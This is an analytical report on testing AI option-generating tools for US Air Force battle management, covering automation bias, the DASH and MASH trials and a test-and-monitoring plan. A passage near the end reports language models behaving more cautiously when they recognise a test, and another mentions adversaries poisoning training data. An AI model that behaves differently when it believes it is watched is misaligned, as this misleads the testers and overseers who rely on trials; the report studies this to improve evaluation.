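A short list takes less time to read, which matters to a pilot with 25 minutes of fuel. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a list whose length varied. In a game, 1,600 participants chose which burning patch of forest to put out next. An AI scored every patch, and participants could choose only from those scoring within a set margin of the top score. With the margin that worked best, they scored about 30% better than people playing alone and about 2% better than the AI alone.

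This is good evidence that a short list can help, but the players were online volunteers in a toy game, and the program blocked every choice outside the list. Some of the gain must have come from preventing bad moves, which an operator who can overrule the tool could still make. A margin on scores also favours near-copies, like 8-4-0, 7-5-0 and 6-6-0 in the twelve-aircraft example. It makes more sense to show one option for each different main risk. If only one plan is workable, the tool should show it and state that it found no other.

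Listing the best plan first saves time, provided that the commander chose the weights behind the ranking. But people tend to favour the top of a list. Candidates named first on a ballot often gain a few extra votes, even though voters are under much less pressure than an air battle manager. Random order would spread that advantage evenly, but operators could no longer learn where to look. A reasonable compromise is to sort by something the operator can check, such as the smallest fuel margin, and allow re-sorting, although this still favours the quantity the designer chose for the initial sort.

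**Should the tool recommend an option?** If the tool's ranking is usually right, hiding it wastes useful information, but showing it immediately risks anchoring the operator. The tool could ask the operator to mark a first choice before it shows its own. Both aircraft-recognition surveys used this sequence, but neither compared it with giving the advice first, so it is unknown whether the sequence helps. It also takes a few extra seconds, and an operator in a hurry may mark any option just to see the tool's choice.

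Corbett (2026), of the US Army Cyber Institute, writes in *AGAMOTTO* that the Army's command systems lack an effective way to show uncertainty. He is building a planning tool for small units that would show a range of outcomes, depending on the enemy's route, intent and strength. A range shows uncertainty that a single score hides, but it can also overload people. Holland Michel notes that dense displays of uncertainty may make decisions worse. Corbett plans to study the burden on small-unit leaders but has not yet done so.

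Stating an assumption in plain words may be more useful than giving a range. In June 2015, an air strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. The ICRC study reports that the software's estimate of the danger to civilians did not allow for secondary explosions. That omission hardly matters for most targets, but it invalidated the estimate for a building full of explosives. A military official told investigators that anyone who knew what the building was should not have relied on the figure. The line "assumes nothing at the target explodes" would have shown the problem to whoever read it. A screen full of such lines would make the important ones hard to find, so the tool should pick out the few assumptions that could change the choice. For plan C, that would be the tanker's position and how old that information is.

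The software can show operators what it discarded and why by counting the rejected plans under each reason, since nobody can read hundreds of them. The screen could show that of the 91 ways to split the twelve aircraft, 36 lacked fuel, 30 lacked parking and 20 were worse on the stated aims. Selecting "parking" would bring up plans that narrowly failed, such as 9-3-0. One objection is that this tempts operators to reopen settled questions while fuel runs down. Keeping the details one click away is a reasonable way to address that risk.

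Refusing every option should be as easy as accepting one. If accepting takes one click but refusing takes a typed explanation and a call to a superior, the interface favours acceptance. Selecting "None of these" should take the operator to a useful next step, such as a blank plan or a request for different options. It is just as important that operators can change the limits the system works within. In the thunderstorm case, Layton's computer proposed the dangerous eastern route when pilots allowed no rain or turbulence, and the better western one when they allowed a little of each. But three of the ten pilots who could set the limits themselves still chose the eastern route, so this control is not enough on its own. Holland Michel also cites evidence that people may accept a system's output less critically if they set it up themselves.

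CSET warns that language models can invent justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. A fluent written explanation of why plan A is best mostly makes the plan more appealing. If the explanation links each claim to a dated report, the operator can check it.

### When the organisation sets the default

Training, system design and unit practice also shape operators' habits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET report, examines these influences through three case studies. One uses Tesla's Autopilot to show how users may trust a system beyond its abilities. Another compares technical design at Airbus and Boeing. Airbus's flight computers normally stop pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing has traditionally let pilots override such limits. The report describes incidents involving both manufacturers, so neither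 approach eliminates automation bias.

The third case compares two American air defence systems. CSET describes the Army's use of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's use of Aegis as biased towards the human. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, and to a practice of defaulting to automatic settings. An option tool with one plan already selected could create the same habit.

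The *Vincennes*, which shot down an airliner, also used Aegis. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin cite the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew overrode correct data. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) instead attributes the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. In one Patriot failure, the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but they did not hurry it because they doubted that crews would run the system that long without a restart. Closer contact with the crews would have corrected that belief.

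These explanations can all be partly true. Case studies of accidents show how a failure can happen, but not how often a given default or habit leads to one, because they leave out the days without accidents.

### Which remedies have evidence

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Let operators draft a plan before seeing suggestions | Layton and colleagues compared sketching with automatic suggestions; fewer pilots took the poor route, but the groups were small and sketching caused other errors |
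| Let operators change the limits | The same experiment included this; three of ten still took the poor route |
| Restrict people to a short list | Straitouri and colleagues found better scores in a game that blocked all other choices |
| State how well the tool has been tested | Two surveys found that this changes how often people follow advice, but not that it helps them tell good advice from bad |
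| Teach operators about AI | Cadets did better than civilians, but no trial isolated the effect of teaching |
| Show a range of outcomes | Corbett proposes it; the user study is still to come |
| Cross-check against another source, with time to deliberate | The ICRC recommends it |
| Examine and qualify operators | CSET recommends it for anyone involved in lethal operations |
| Make "none of these" as easy as accepting | None of these experiments tested it |

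Research outside the armed forces gives some guidance on the untested rows. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the advice and verify it independently. They also cite Lyell and Coiera (2016), who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A very good tool may therefore need more safeguards against careless acceptance than a mediocre one, because its operators get little practice at spotting its errors.

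A simulator experiment could easily fill in the last row. Half the air battle managers would see the nearly identical plans, and the other half would see the plans with different risks. Both lists would leave out the best plan, and the experimenters would count how many managers in each group asked for it.

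## What trials against human planners have shown

The US Air Force has compared option-generating software with human air battle managers several times since April 2025. It calls most of these experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, and in May 2026 it ran a larger one called MASH. The most quoted result is from DASH-3, where 97% of the best tool's options were workable, compared with 48% of people's options. The tool did well, but these figures do not mean that such software plans twice as well as people.

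### How the experiments work

Each experiment tests part of the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which Colonel Jonathan Zall developed for the Air Force in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. The software teams have worked on three decisions that follow one another.

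Suppose a pilot has ejected over the sea. The first step, "perceive actionable entity", identifies possible responses, such as rescuing the pilot or dropping supplies. "Match effectors" then picks the best available means, perhaps a helicopter from a nearby ship. "Generate battle courses of action" completes the options by adding what the helicopter needs, such as fuel, an escort and a route.

The model was also meant to make tools measurable. In the Department of the Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2024), officials told industry that it must provide quantitative measures of performance within a common scenario. The Air Force has published only a few of them.

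DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes how the experiments run. Air battle managers first work through a scenario with their usual tools to set a baseline. Software teams watch them, then spend two weeks writing code and trying it in similar scenarios while the battle managers suggest improvements. An officer from the squadron that hosts the experiments said that people go into a test expecting to pass, whereas his team expects to discover new things.

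The battle managers always work without the tool first, which favours the software because they have had more practice at this kind of problem by the time they use it. Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The battle managers also helped to shape the tools, which may suit them better than they would suit a crew new to them.

### DASH-1: deciding what to do about an object

Sources give different dates for the first experiment. The Dayton Daily News dates it to June 2025, but AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* gives April, and the official photographs are dated 8 April. The Air Force published its account on 16 June, which probably explains the later date.

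Four companies and a military coding team built tools for the first of the three steps, and US and Canadian air battle managers tried them. The tools recommended actions within limits such as the rules of engagement. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the account by the Air Force's press office, reports that average decision time fell to one-seventh when people had the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

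The software produced three times as many solutions but covered more than twice as many problems, so it produced less than one and a half times as many solutions per problem. Much of the gain therefore came from covering more problems. If "on par" means that the same share of answers was wrong, the software also produced three times as many wrong answers, which somebody would have to catch.

### DASH-2: matching weapons to targets

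In July 2025, six companies and a military team built tools to rank the weapon systems available against a given target. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the series, gave the best-known speeds to reporters. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten options, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. By these figures, the software was 120 times faster for a whole set of options and 400 times faster per option:

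| | People | Software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole set | 16 minutes | 8 seconds | 120 |
| Options in the set | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Time per option | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 400 |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used the figure of 400 times faster, which is correct as a speed per option. An operator waiting for a list would notice that the whole list arrived 120 times faster. The seven extra options that account for the difference are useful only if one of them is better than the first three.

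Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, gave a much lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, saying that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. If people took 16 minutes, the software would have taken one minute, not eight seconds. The Air Force has not explained the difference. Ohlund's figure may be an average over all the tools, or may include steps that General Claude left out.

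The numbers of options don't match either. Ohlund reported a thirtyfold increase, but also said two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, a hundred times the three that General Claude attributed to people. No operator can read 300 options, so most of this output is useful only if the software narrows it down well.

None of these speeds appears to include the time needed to check the results. If an operator spends 30 seconds on each of the ten options, the whole job takes just over five minutes, and the software's speed advantage falls from 120 times to about three times.

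The options also contained mistakes. General Claude said that they "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. An operator could easily miss this mistake, because the weapon would otherwise suit the target. The squadron's commander said that some wrong answers in the early experiments arose because the Air Force had not supplied weather data. Missing data partly explains these errors, but they also show an advantage of human planners, who consider the weather without being told to.

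Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" but gives no error rate for either side. The only percentages come from one company's tool. A single change to its algorithm "would have" raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to over 90%. The 70% appears to be measured, but the 90% is an estimate. A fix designed after seeing the errors nearly always removes them, and only testing it on new problems can show whether it causes others.

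The figures do not measure the benefit of suggesting options that an operator might overlook. A sergeant who took part told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. A tool that reliably suggested such alternatives would be worth having even if it were no faster.

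### DASH-3: producing complete options

The third experiment, in September 2025, is the most relevant to the eight fighters, because one of its problems was rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged. Other problems included planning an air strike, investigating a strange electronic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. Six companies and a military team supplied the tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain.

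Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software generated options in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's options, 97% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's options. Henley also quotes Ohlund as saying the software was "up to 90% faster". That doesn't quite match the reported times, since 90% less than 19 minutes is nearly two minutes.

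In its public accounts of the three 2025 experiments, the Air Force does not say how many people took part, how many options the assessors scored, what made an option viable, or whether the assessors knew which options came from software. If the percentages are simple shares, the assessors must have scored at least 29 of the best tool's options and 21 of the people's, because smaller totals cannot produce shares that round to 97% and 48%. A gap that large across 50 independent options would almost never arise by chance, but options from the same crew are not independent. If the people formed only two or three crews, one crew's misreading of the briefing could have spoiled many options.

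Ohlund explained several other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. One is that the 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% is presumably an average over all the people. Picking the best tool after scoring inflates the software's result. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the 97%, because if all seven tools had been no better than people, and assessors had scored 29 options from each, the top score would have been about 60%. But the other six tools may have done much worse, and the Air Force has not named the winner, so a buyer can't tell which product earned the score.

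Both sides received about 20 pages of documents before the experiment, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of weapon performance. The winning company had reworked every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance into a form its software could use. The published time of under a minute does not include that work. In a real battle, much of the information would arrive late or in the wrong format, with nobody free to tidy it. The human planners often forgot or misremembered what they had read, and it would be useful to know how they would have done with the company's cleaned-up tables.

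The organisers also deliberately took operators beyond their normal training, giving them an hour to solve problems that involved air, sea, space and electronic warfare. Most had worked mainly on air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48% is therefore a poor guide to how an experienced air battle manager would handle a diversion. The Air Force could settle this by publishing the scores for each problem separately. However, joint operations were also new to the tools, and operators most need help with unfamiliar problems.

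Using unclassified data let companies take part without months of security checks, but the operators had to plan with approximations of the real figures they knew, a difficulty that software does not face. The experiment also did not show whether a tool would work on the classified networks where it would have to run.

The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress by constantly demanding an immediate plan. This was realistic, since air battle managers do work under pressure, and a tool that is unaffected by stress is useful to them. But the same stressed operator would still have to check the tool's options, and the published comparison omits that step.

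Generating options is one of 13 steps in making an executable plan. If each step took a person 19 minutes, the whole process would take just over four hours, and cutting option generation to one minute would save only 7% of that time. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but 3% of the best tool's options still failed for some other reason. The experiment did not test whether the tools had overcome their trouble with weather, because the simulation could not fully include it. Instead, people announced airfield closures and delays.

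### MASH and other recent experiments

In November 2025, the Air Force tested tools closer to operational use, including the Maven Smart System, in an experiment called Capstone 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* (2025), the scenario included bad weather and closed air bases, so it was closer to a real diversion. Officials said the tools let operators create new options rapidly, but the article gives no figures comparing the tools with people working unaided.

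MASH, held in May 2026, linked all three steps. Six companies and a military team took part again, and members of the Space Force joined the air battle managers. Each simulation used tools from three makers: one worked out what could be done, another matched means to those actions, and the third built the options. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking a week earlier but could complete five or six in the same time with the tool.

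That works out at about ten minutes for each tasking. The gain is close to the sevenfold one in DASH-1 and far below 120 or 400 times. This is one captain's impression after a week of practice, but it is probably the better guide to how much a fielded tool would speed up an operator, because it describes people finishing a job with the tool's help.

Henley gives no viability score for MASH, although such a score matters more for a chain of tools than for a single tool. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, only 73% of the final options rest on three correct steps. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the analysis was still going on and that initial trends showed a significant gain in speed. An Air Force researcher reported more and better options in the second week and credited the developers' quick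 changes. The operators judged the tools' logic with the developers sitting directly behind them, an arrangement that is useful for improving software but unlikely to produce an impartial verdict.

Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a Space Force member leading the crew. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that new software measured the runs with and without the tools in real time. The Air Force therefore has the data for a better comparison, but Henley gives none of the measurements.

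### Trials by others

Trials outside the Air Force's series are few, and those with human planners mostly concern an earlier stage of planning. An experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, described in Small Wars Journal (2026), compared a traditional staff with one that used AI agents on a Palantir platform for mission analysis, which comes before anyone drafts an option. The experiment found clear gains in efficiency and in written products, but also a need for human oversight. The college is not a supplier, so it has less reason to overstate the product's benefits. But comparing one staff with another cannot separate the tool's effect from differences between the people.

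Scale AI is building Thunderforge, a planning project, for the Pentagon, and its sales page, *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, advertises mission analysis that is 36% faster. A news digest, *Media Monitor* (2026), attributes the figure to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", which it does not name. The planning teams reportedly matched or exceeded the quality of control groups that worked without the tool. Thunderforge serves operational and strategic planning (Breaking Defense, 2025), so even reliable results would be weak evidence about an air battle manager's tool.

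Control groups would make this a stronger design than the DASH experiments. But without the tester's name, the number of teams or the scoring rules, the 36% remains the supplier's unverified claim. The figure was for mission analysis, but Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, sponsored material for an eBook, applies it to all planning time. If mission analysis takes a third of that time, making it 36% faster saves only 12% overall.

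There is even less evidence from other countries. Canadian and British operators took part in DASH-3, but the US Air Force designed and scored it. The Chinese system from Zhengzhou University competed against other programs, and the Swedish researchers did not test their display with officers. Given the secrecy that Park and colleagues describe, there may well be good trials that outsiders have not seen.

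In the COA-GPT experiment, which did publish its scoring rule and number of runs, the human expert scored slightly higher on average than the software. This is consistent with DASH-3, because the expert was playing one familiar kind of game, and it suggests that people do much better when they know the task.

### Which comparisons are fair

Software produces a first set of options far faster than people do, and no reasonable change to the experiments would reverse that. The speed comparisons are fair as measurements of drafting, but it is unfair to present them as the speed of a decision, which also includes reading and checking the options and choosing one.

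For a buyer, the right comparison is between people with the tool and people without it. DASH-1 and MASH come closest to this, though practice may account for part of the gain in each. An Air Force researcher told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams would outperform any person or machine alone. That is plausible, but the headline figures from DASH-3 don't test it, because they compare software with people and include no score for the two together.

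The 97% and 48% figures are fair evidence that one well-prepared tool produced more workable options than hurried people facing unfamiliar problems. They do not show that a typical tool would beat an experienced air battle manager at diverting eight fighters to other airfields.

### What viability leaves out

Viability is judged pass or fail for each option separately, so the score doesn't measure whether the operator received a good set of options to choose from. Three near-copies of plan A would score 100% because all three work. Plans A, B and C would score 67% if the tanker in plan C had flown out of reach, but only this set would let the air battle manager decide whether to have three fighters rearmed by nightfall.

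A low score also matters less if the operator can recognise the bad options. If three independent options each have a 48% chance of being viable, the chance that at least one would work is 86%. A team that can identify a viable option has lost some time but still has a usable plan. Under pressure, people may not be able to identify it, and then the tool's score of 97% is a large advantage.

A viable option may also be unfinished. A lieutenant who took part in DASH-3 described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions", a good foundation that still needed work. The accounts of the experiment do not include how long that work took.

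The Air Force gave both sides the commander's intent in DASH-3, but it has not published a score for how well the options served that intent. It also has not reported whether the best plan was among the options, or whether a lawyer would have approved them. These omissions will matter more in future experiments, because Ohlund wants to give operators ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Most of the options may then be viable, and the assessors will have to judge which a good commander would choose.

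## Testing a tool before and after it is fielded

The Air Force's experiments measured how fast software drafts options and, in some cases, how many of the options would work. Anyone deciding whether to field a tool needs to know more, and has to keep checking the tool once operators rely on it. A full test plan has eight steps. The buyer should write down what counts as failure at each step before seeing any results, because a bad score is easy to explain away afterwards.

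| Step | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the permitted uses | Testers disagree about whether a request is in scope, or the tool answers one that is not |
| 2. Choose the measures | Buyer and supplier cannot name in advance a score that would stop the purchase |
| 3. Build scenarios | The developer has seen them, or every one has a workable answer |
| 4. Test the software alone | Any unlawful option, or a score below the pass mark in typical or worst cases |
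| 5. Test people with and without the tool | People decide no better with it, or overlook too many planted errors |
| 6. Test in realistic conditions | A dead feed or a single false report changes the advice, and nothing on the screen shows it |
| 7. Monitor the tool in use | Performance falls and nobody notices within the agreed time |
| 8. Retest after any change to model, data or interface | A new version goes live untested, or breaks cases that the old one handled |

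The permitted uses should be narrow enough to test. The air battle manager's tool, for example, might be permitted only to assign up to 20 friendly aircraft to known airfields and tankers, using fuel reports less than five minutes old. Testers can then try 21 aircraft, or a ten-minute-old report. They should also ask for something well outside the limits, such as a strike on the missile launchers, and the tool passes if it declines. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes early demonstrations of language-model products that would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, generate courses of action and send commands to vehicles. It warns that without clear limits, operators are likely to use such a product for tasks that nobody has tested.

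### Seven separate measures

| Measure | How to test it on the eight fighters | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Viability | Recalculate fuel, parking and timing from the true figures | A fighter lands with less than its ten-minute reserve |
| Lawfulness | A military lawyer reviews each option without knowing who or what produced it | The lawyer would forbid an option |
| Quality | Officers score each option against the commander's intent, also without knowing its source | No fighter can rearm by nightfall, although the intent required it |
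| Variety | Look for a single event that would ruin every option | One closed airfield ruins all three, although a plan that avoids it exists |
| Missing good options | Experienced officers list the good plans before the test | None of those plans reaches the screen |
| Calibration | Compare each stated chance of success with how often such options work | Only 75% of the options marked "90%" work |
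| Final human decision | Score what the operator ordered, given what the operator could have known | Operators order worse plans with the tool than without it |

Lawfulness and fuel safety need limits that no other result can offset. If a supplier combined the test results into one score, a high mark for variety could hide the fact that some options would leave a pilot without fuel.

Missing options are the hardest to measure because there is nothing on the screen to score. In a small problem, a computer can list every workable plan, such as the 25 ways to split the twelve aircraft. In a larger one, testers have to use the officers' list instead. They can then search the tool's records to find out where it lost a good plan, since different faults need different repairs. The tool may never have generated the plan, may have wrongly rejected it on fuel, or may have dropped it as too similar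 to another.

As well as calibration, testers need to check that the options that work tend to get higher figures than those that don't. If 70% of a tool's options work and it marks every option "70%", the figures are perfectly calibrated but do not help the operator choose.

### Scenarios the developer has not seen

Operational testing checks whether ordinary users can do their jobs with a system in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the US rules for testing systems that use AI in this way. Testers must keep a set of cases that does not overlap with the training data, and must not share it with the developer, because a developer who knows the test can build a tool to pass it, even unintentionally. The set must include unfamiliar situations and account for faulty inputs, and it should grow over time.

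However, the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI (which includes language models), two of the four main methods of generating options. The department intends to add them once test procedures mature. The Department of Defense (2025) described the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" in its guidebook on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. For now, anyone buying a tool built on a language model has to work out much of how to test it without the manual.

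A good set of test cases for the diversion would include ordinary days, a tanker that turns back and a wrong runway record. It would also include a case with no airfield in range, where the right output is that no workable plan exists. Testers should give the tool information in the form it takes in real operations, without tidying it up beforehand as was done for the winning tool in DASH-3.

### How much a high score proves

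One company's tool in DASH-2 gave valid recommendations about 70% of the time, and the best tool in DASH-3 reached 97%. The gap is wider for whole sets of options. If each option's validity is independent of the others, all ten options in a set would be valid about 3% of the time for the first tool (0.70 to the power of 10) and about 74% of the time for the second. Even the better tool would therefore include at least one invalid option in about a quarter of its sets of ten.

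These calculations assume the options fail independently, but options often share an error. Suppose an outdated runway record makes every option invalid in 20% of cases, and each option is valid with probability 0.875 in the rest. The average is still 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.70. But all ten options are now valid in 21% of cases instead of 3%, and an operator who sees three options has no valid one in 20% of cases instead of under 3%. A tool with independent errors and a tool with this shared error would both score 70%, so testers should also report how often every option in a set was invalid.

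A score is only an estimate of the tool's true rate. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of options that passed, n is the number tested and z is 1.96. If 97 of 100 options pass, the interval for the true pass rate is roughly 91% to 99%. All ten options in a set would be valid 39% of the time if the true rate were 91%, and 90% of the time if it were 99%.

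Shared errors make the interval wider. Suppose the 100 options came from ten scenarios, with ten options each, and the correlation between options in the same scenario is 0.5. They provide about as much evidence as 18 independent options, and the interval runs from about 78% to nearly 100%. One option from each of a hundred scenarios would be much better evidence.

A tool that gets through 100 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate near 3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in 100 trials is (1 − p) to the power of 100, which stays above 5% until p reaches 2.95%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. US forces struck about 340 targets a day with Maven's help, and a tool used that often would fail about ten times a day at a 3% rate. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 by the same standard, testers need about 3,000 trials without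 a failure.

Random scenarios measure typical performance but can easily miss rare failures. An aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know where it does not, for example near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that no theory predicts where a machine-learning model will fail, and that failures may be scattered among ordinary conditions. A diversion tool might handle 40 and 42 minutes of fuel correctly but fail at 41. The guidebook therefore recommends also searching for the worst cases, using each result to choose the next test. Testers have to keep these results separate from those of the random scenarios, because a search for failures finds them more often than operators would meet them in ordinary use.

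### Combat models that nobody has validated

Testers can calculate fuel and parking themselves, but when an enemy shoots back, they usually have to score the options in a simulator. Someone must first validate the simulator by comparing its predictions with real events. Probasco and colleagues report that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. They rely on a 2022 review by Minguela-Castro, Heradio and Cerrada and do not give a number. The finding is plausible, because battles are rare, the records are poor and nobody can fight the same battle again with a different plan.

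A program that trains in an unvalidated simulator and then scores well in the same one may only have learned the simulator's quirks. Testers can reduce this doubt, though not remove it, by comparing the simulator's flight and reloading times with records from exercises. They can also give the tool what a staff knew on the morning of a past exercise and compare its predictions with what happened. A second simulator, built by a different team, provides another check. If the two simulators rank the options differently, the tool should not present either ranking as fact.

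Commanders can keep using imperfect models to think through a campaign, as they long have. But a supplier whose tool displays "80% likely to succeed" should have to show which real events support that figure.

### People with and without the tool

Half the operators should start with the tool and half without it, then swap and work on new scenarios of similar difficulty. Otherwise practice can favour the software, as it did in the DASH experiments. The assessors should not know which operators had the tool. Timing should run until the operator gives an order, so that it includes the time spent checking.

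Such tests usually have too few participants. If operators working alone make good decisions 70% of the time, a test needs about 120 independent decisions with the tool and 120 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85%.

Testers should plant errors in some scenarios, because an average can hide how operators behave when the tool is wrong. Suppose people choose well 80% of the time alone. With the tool, they choose well 95% of the time when its advice is right but only 40% of the time when it is wrong. If the advice is right in 90% of cases, they choose well 89.5% of the time overall. But if it is right in only half the cases, because the adversary has learned to mislead the tool or the weather is unusual, that falls to 67.5%, and they would do better without the tool. The tool improves their choices only if its advice is right more than about 73% of the time. Buyers should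 ask for this threshold, since it helps a commander decide when to switch the tool off.

The Pentagon was still looking for a common system for such tests in March 2026, when US forces were already using Maven in the war with Iran. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a request to industry from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. The system had to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and to simulate stress and failing networks. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, the benchmarks also had to be hard to game. The request covers most of what the DASH comparisons lacked.

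### Missing data, deception and unfamiliar conditions

The next tests take place on the real network, with tired operators and late reports. They must show how the tool and its operator perform when the information is incomplete, false or unlike anything in the training data.

To test how the tool handles missing data, testers cut off one feed at a time. They must confirm that the tool detects and displays the loss, and either plans for both possibilities or produces no plan. If they cut the feed of runway closures and the tool shows the same three plans for the fighters without a warning, it fails the test. The operators must also show that they can divert the aircraft by hand, since a network failure may disable the tool.

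No tool will recognise every deception, but testers can measure how far one false report can move the ranking and check whether the operator can see that the ranking depends on it. If a single unconfirmed message moves plan B from first place to last, the screen should link the change to that message. The manual also requires tests against an adversary who corrupts the training data or tries to fool the finished model. Someone other than the developer should run those tests, because developers tend to test the attacks they already thought of.

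Testers must find out where the tool's performance begins to drop in unfamiliar conditions and whether anyone would notice the drop. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a program that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If it was trained on pictures of Houston, it would not necessarily work in Germany, where the landscape looks different. A diversion tool trained on peacetime flights may do badly on the first day of a war, when several bases close at once. A warning that the current situation resembles few past cases would help the operator if it appeared often enough to be useful but not so often that people ignored it.

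### When a language model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently because it is in a test. In Chupilkin's experiment, one sentence about an alignment test made the models much less likely to start a war. Invented country names, suspiciously tidy data or a neat moral dilemma in a test scenario may give the same hint.

Every calculation above assumes that the trials resemble real use. If a model is more careful in tests, 3,000 trials will give a very precise estimate of the wrong rate. A model trained on accounts of many exercises could also treat a real emergency as an exercise.

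Testers can run the same scenario with and without the signs of a test and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the more cautious ones should not count towards the pass mark. If they match, the tester knows only that those signs made no difference. Testers can also mix old real cases, with their usual mess and spelling mistakes, into the tool's normal traffic. Extra caution during tests is probably less of a problem for a diversion than for questions about war, since a fuel calculation offers little opportunity to look cautious. The parts of the tool that are ordinary programs don't have this problem, which is another reason to let such a program do the fuel check.

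### Monitoring and retesting

Once the tool is in service, reviewers can use its records to test it. They cannot judge it by results alone, because nobody finds out how the rejected options would have turned out. They also need to pick options at random from these records and score them by the same method the assessors used before fielding.

Checking even a small sample of options after a tool is fielded can reveal a drop in quality. Suppose 97% of options were viable in testing, and reviewers check 50 a week and raise an alarm if five or more fail. If viability stayed at 97%, they would raise a false alarm about once a year. If it fell to 90%, they would have a 57% chance of noticing in the first week and an 81% chance within two. A unit that checks ten a week would take much longer to notice, and a busy headquarters may check none.

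A tool's performance can fall even when its software stays the same, because the conditions in which it is used change. The Department of Defense manual gives this as one reason for a monitoring plan that sets out in advance what will trigger a new test. The manual also requires testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version if problems appear. CSET also recommends regularly certifying the units that use such tools, since their members change.

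After a deliberate change, the amount of retesting depends on what changed:

- **Model:** repeat the software tests and then the tests with people. A supplier that hosts the model may replace it without telling anyone, so the contract should fix the version and require notice.
- **Data:** repeat the viability tests and those for missing data. A new airfield database might give runway lengths in feet where the old one used metres.
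- **Interface:** repeat the tests with people. If a designer decides to select the top plan automatically, every option stays the same but operators may accept more bad ones.

The overall score is a poor guide to whether an update is safe. Suppose the old and new versions both pass 97 of 100 scenarios, but the new one fixes the three old failures and introduces three others. Operators who had learned to check for the old failures, such as a wrong position for the tanker, would not know to check for the new ones. Testers should compare the versions case by case and tell operators what has changed.

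### Fielding quickly or testing fully

Testing a tool delays its use by troops, and that delay can also lead to deaths. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, but by 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting, and 20 people could do work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. If the Army had required Maven to pass its first test, it might have dropped the project. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend putting new tools into command centres during real operations so that engineers can learn from the users.

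This example is at least as good an argument for repeated testing as for speed, because the early trial exposed the problems. The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 measures labour, not how many of the targets were correct.

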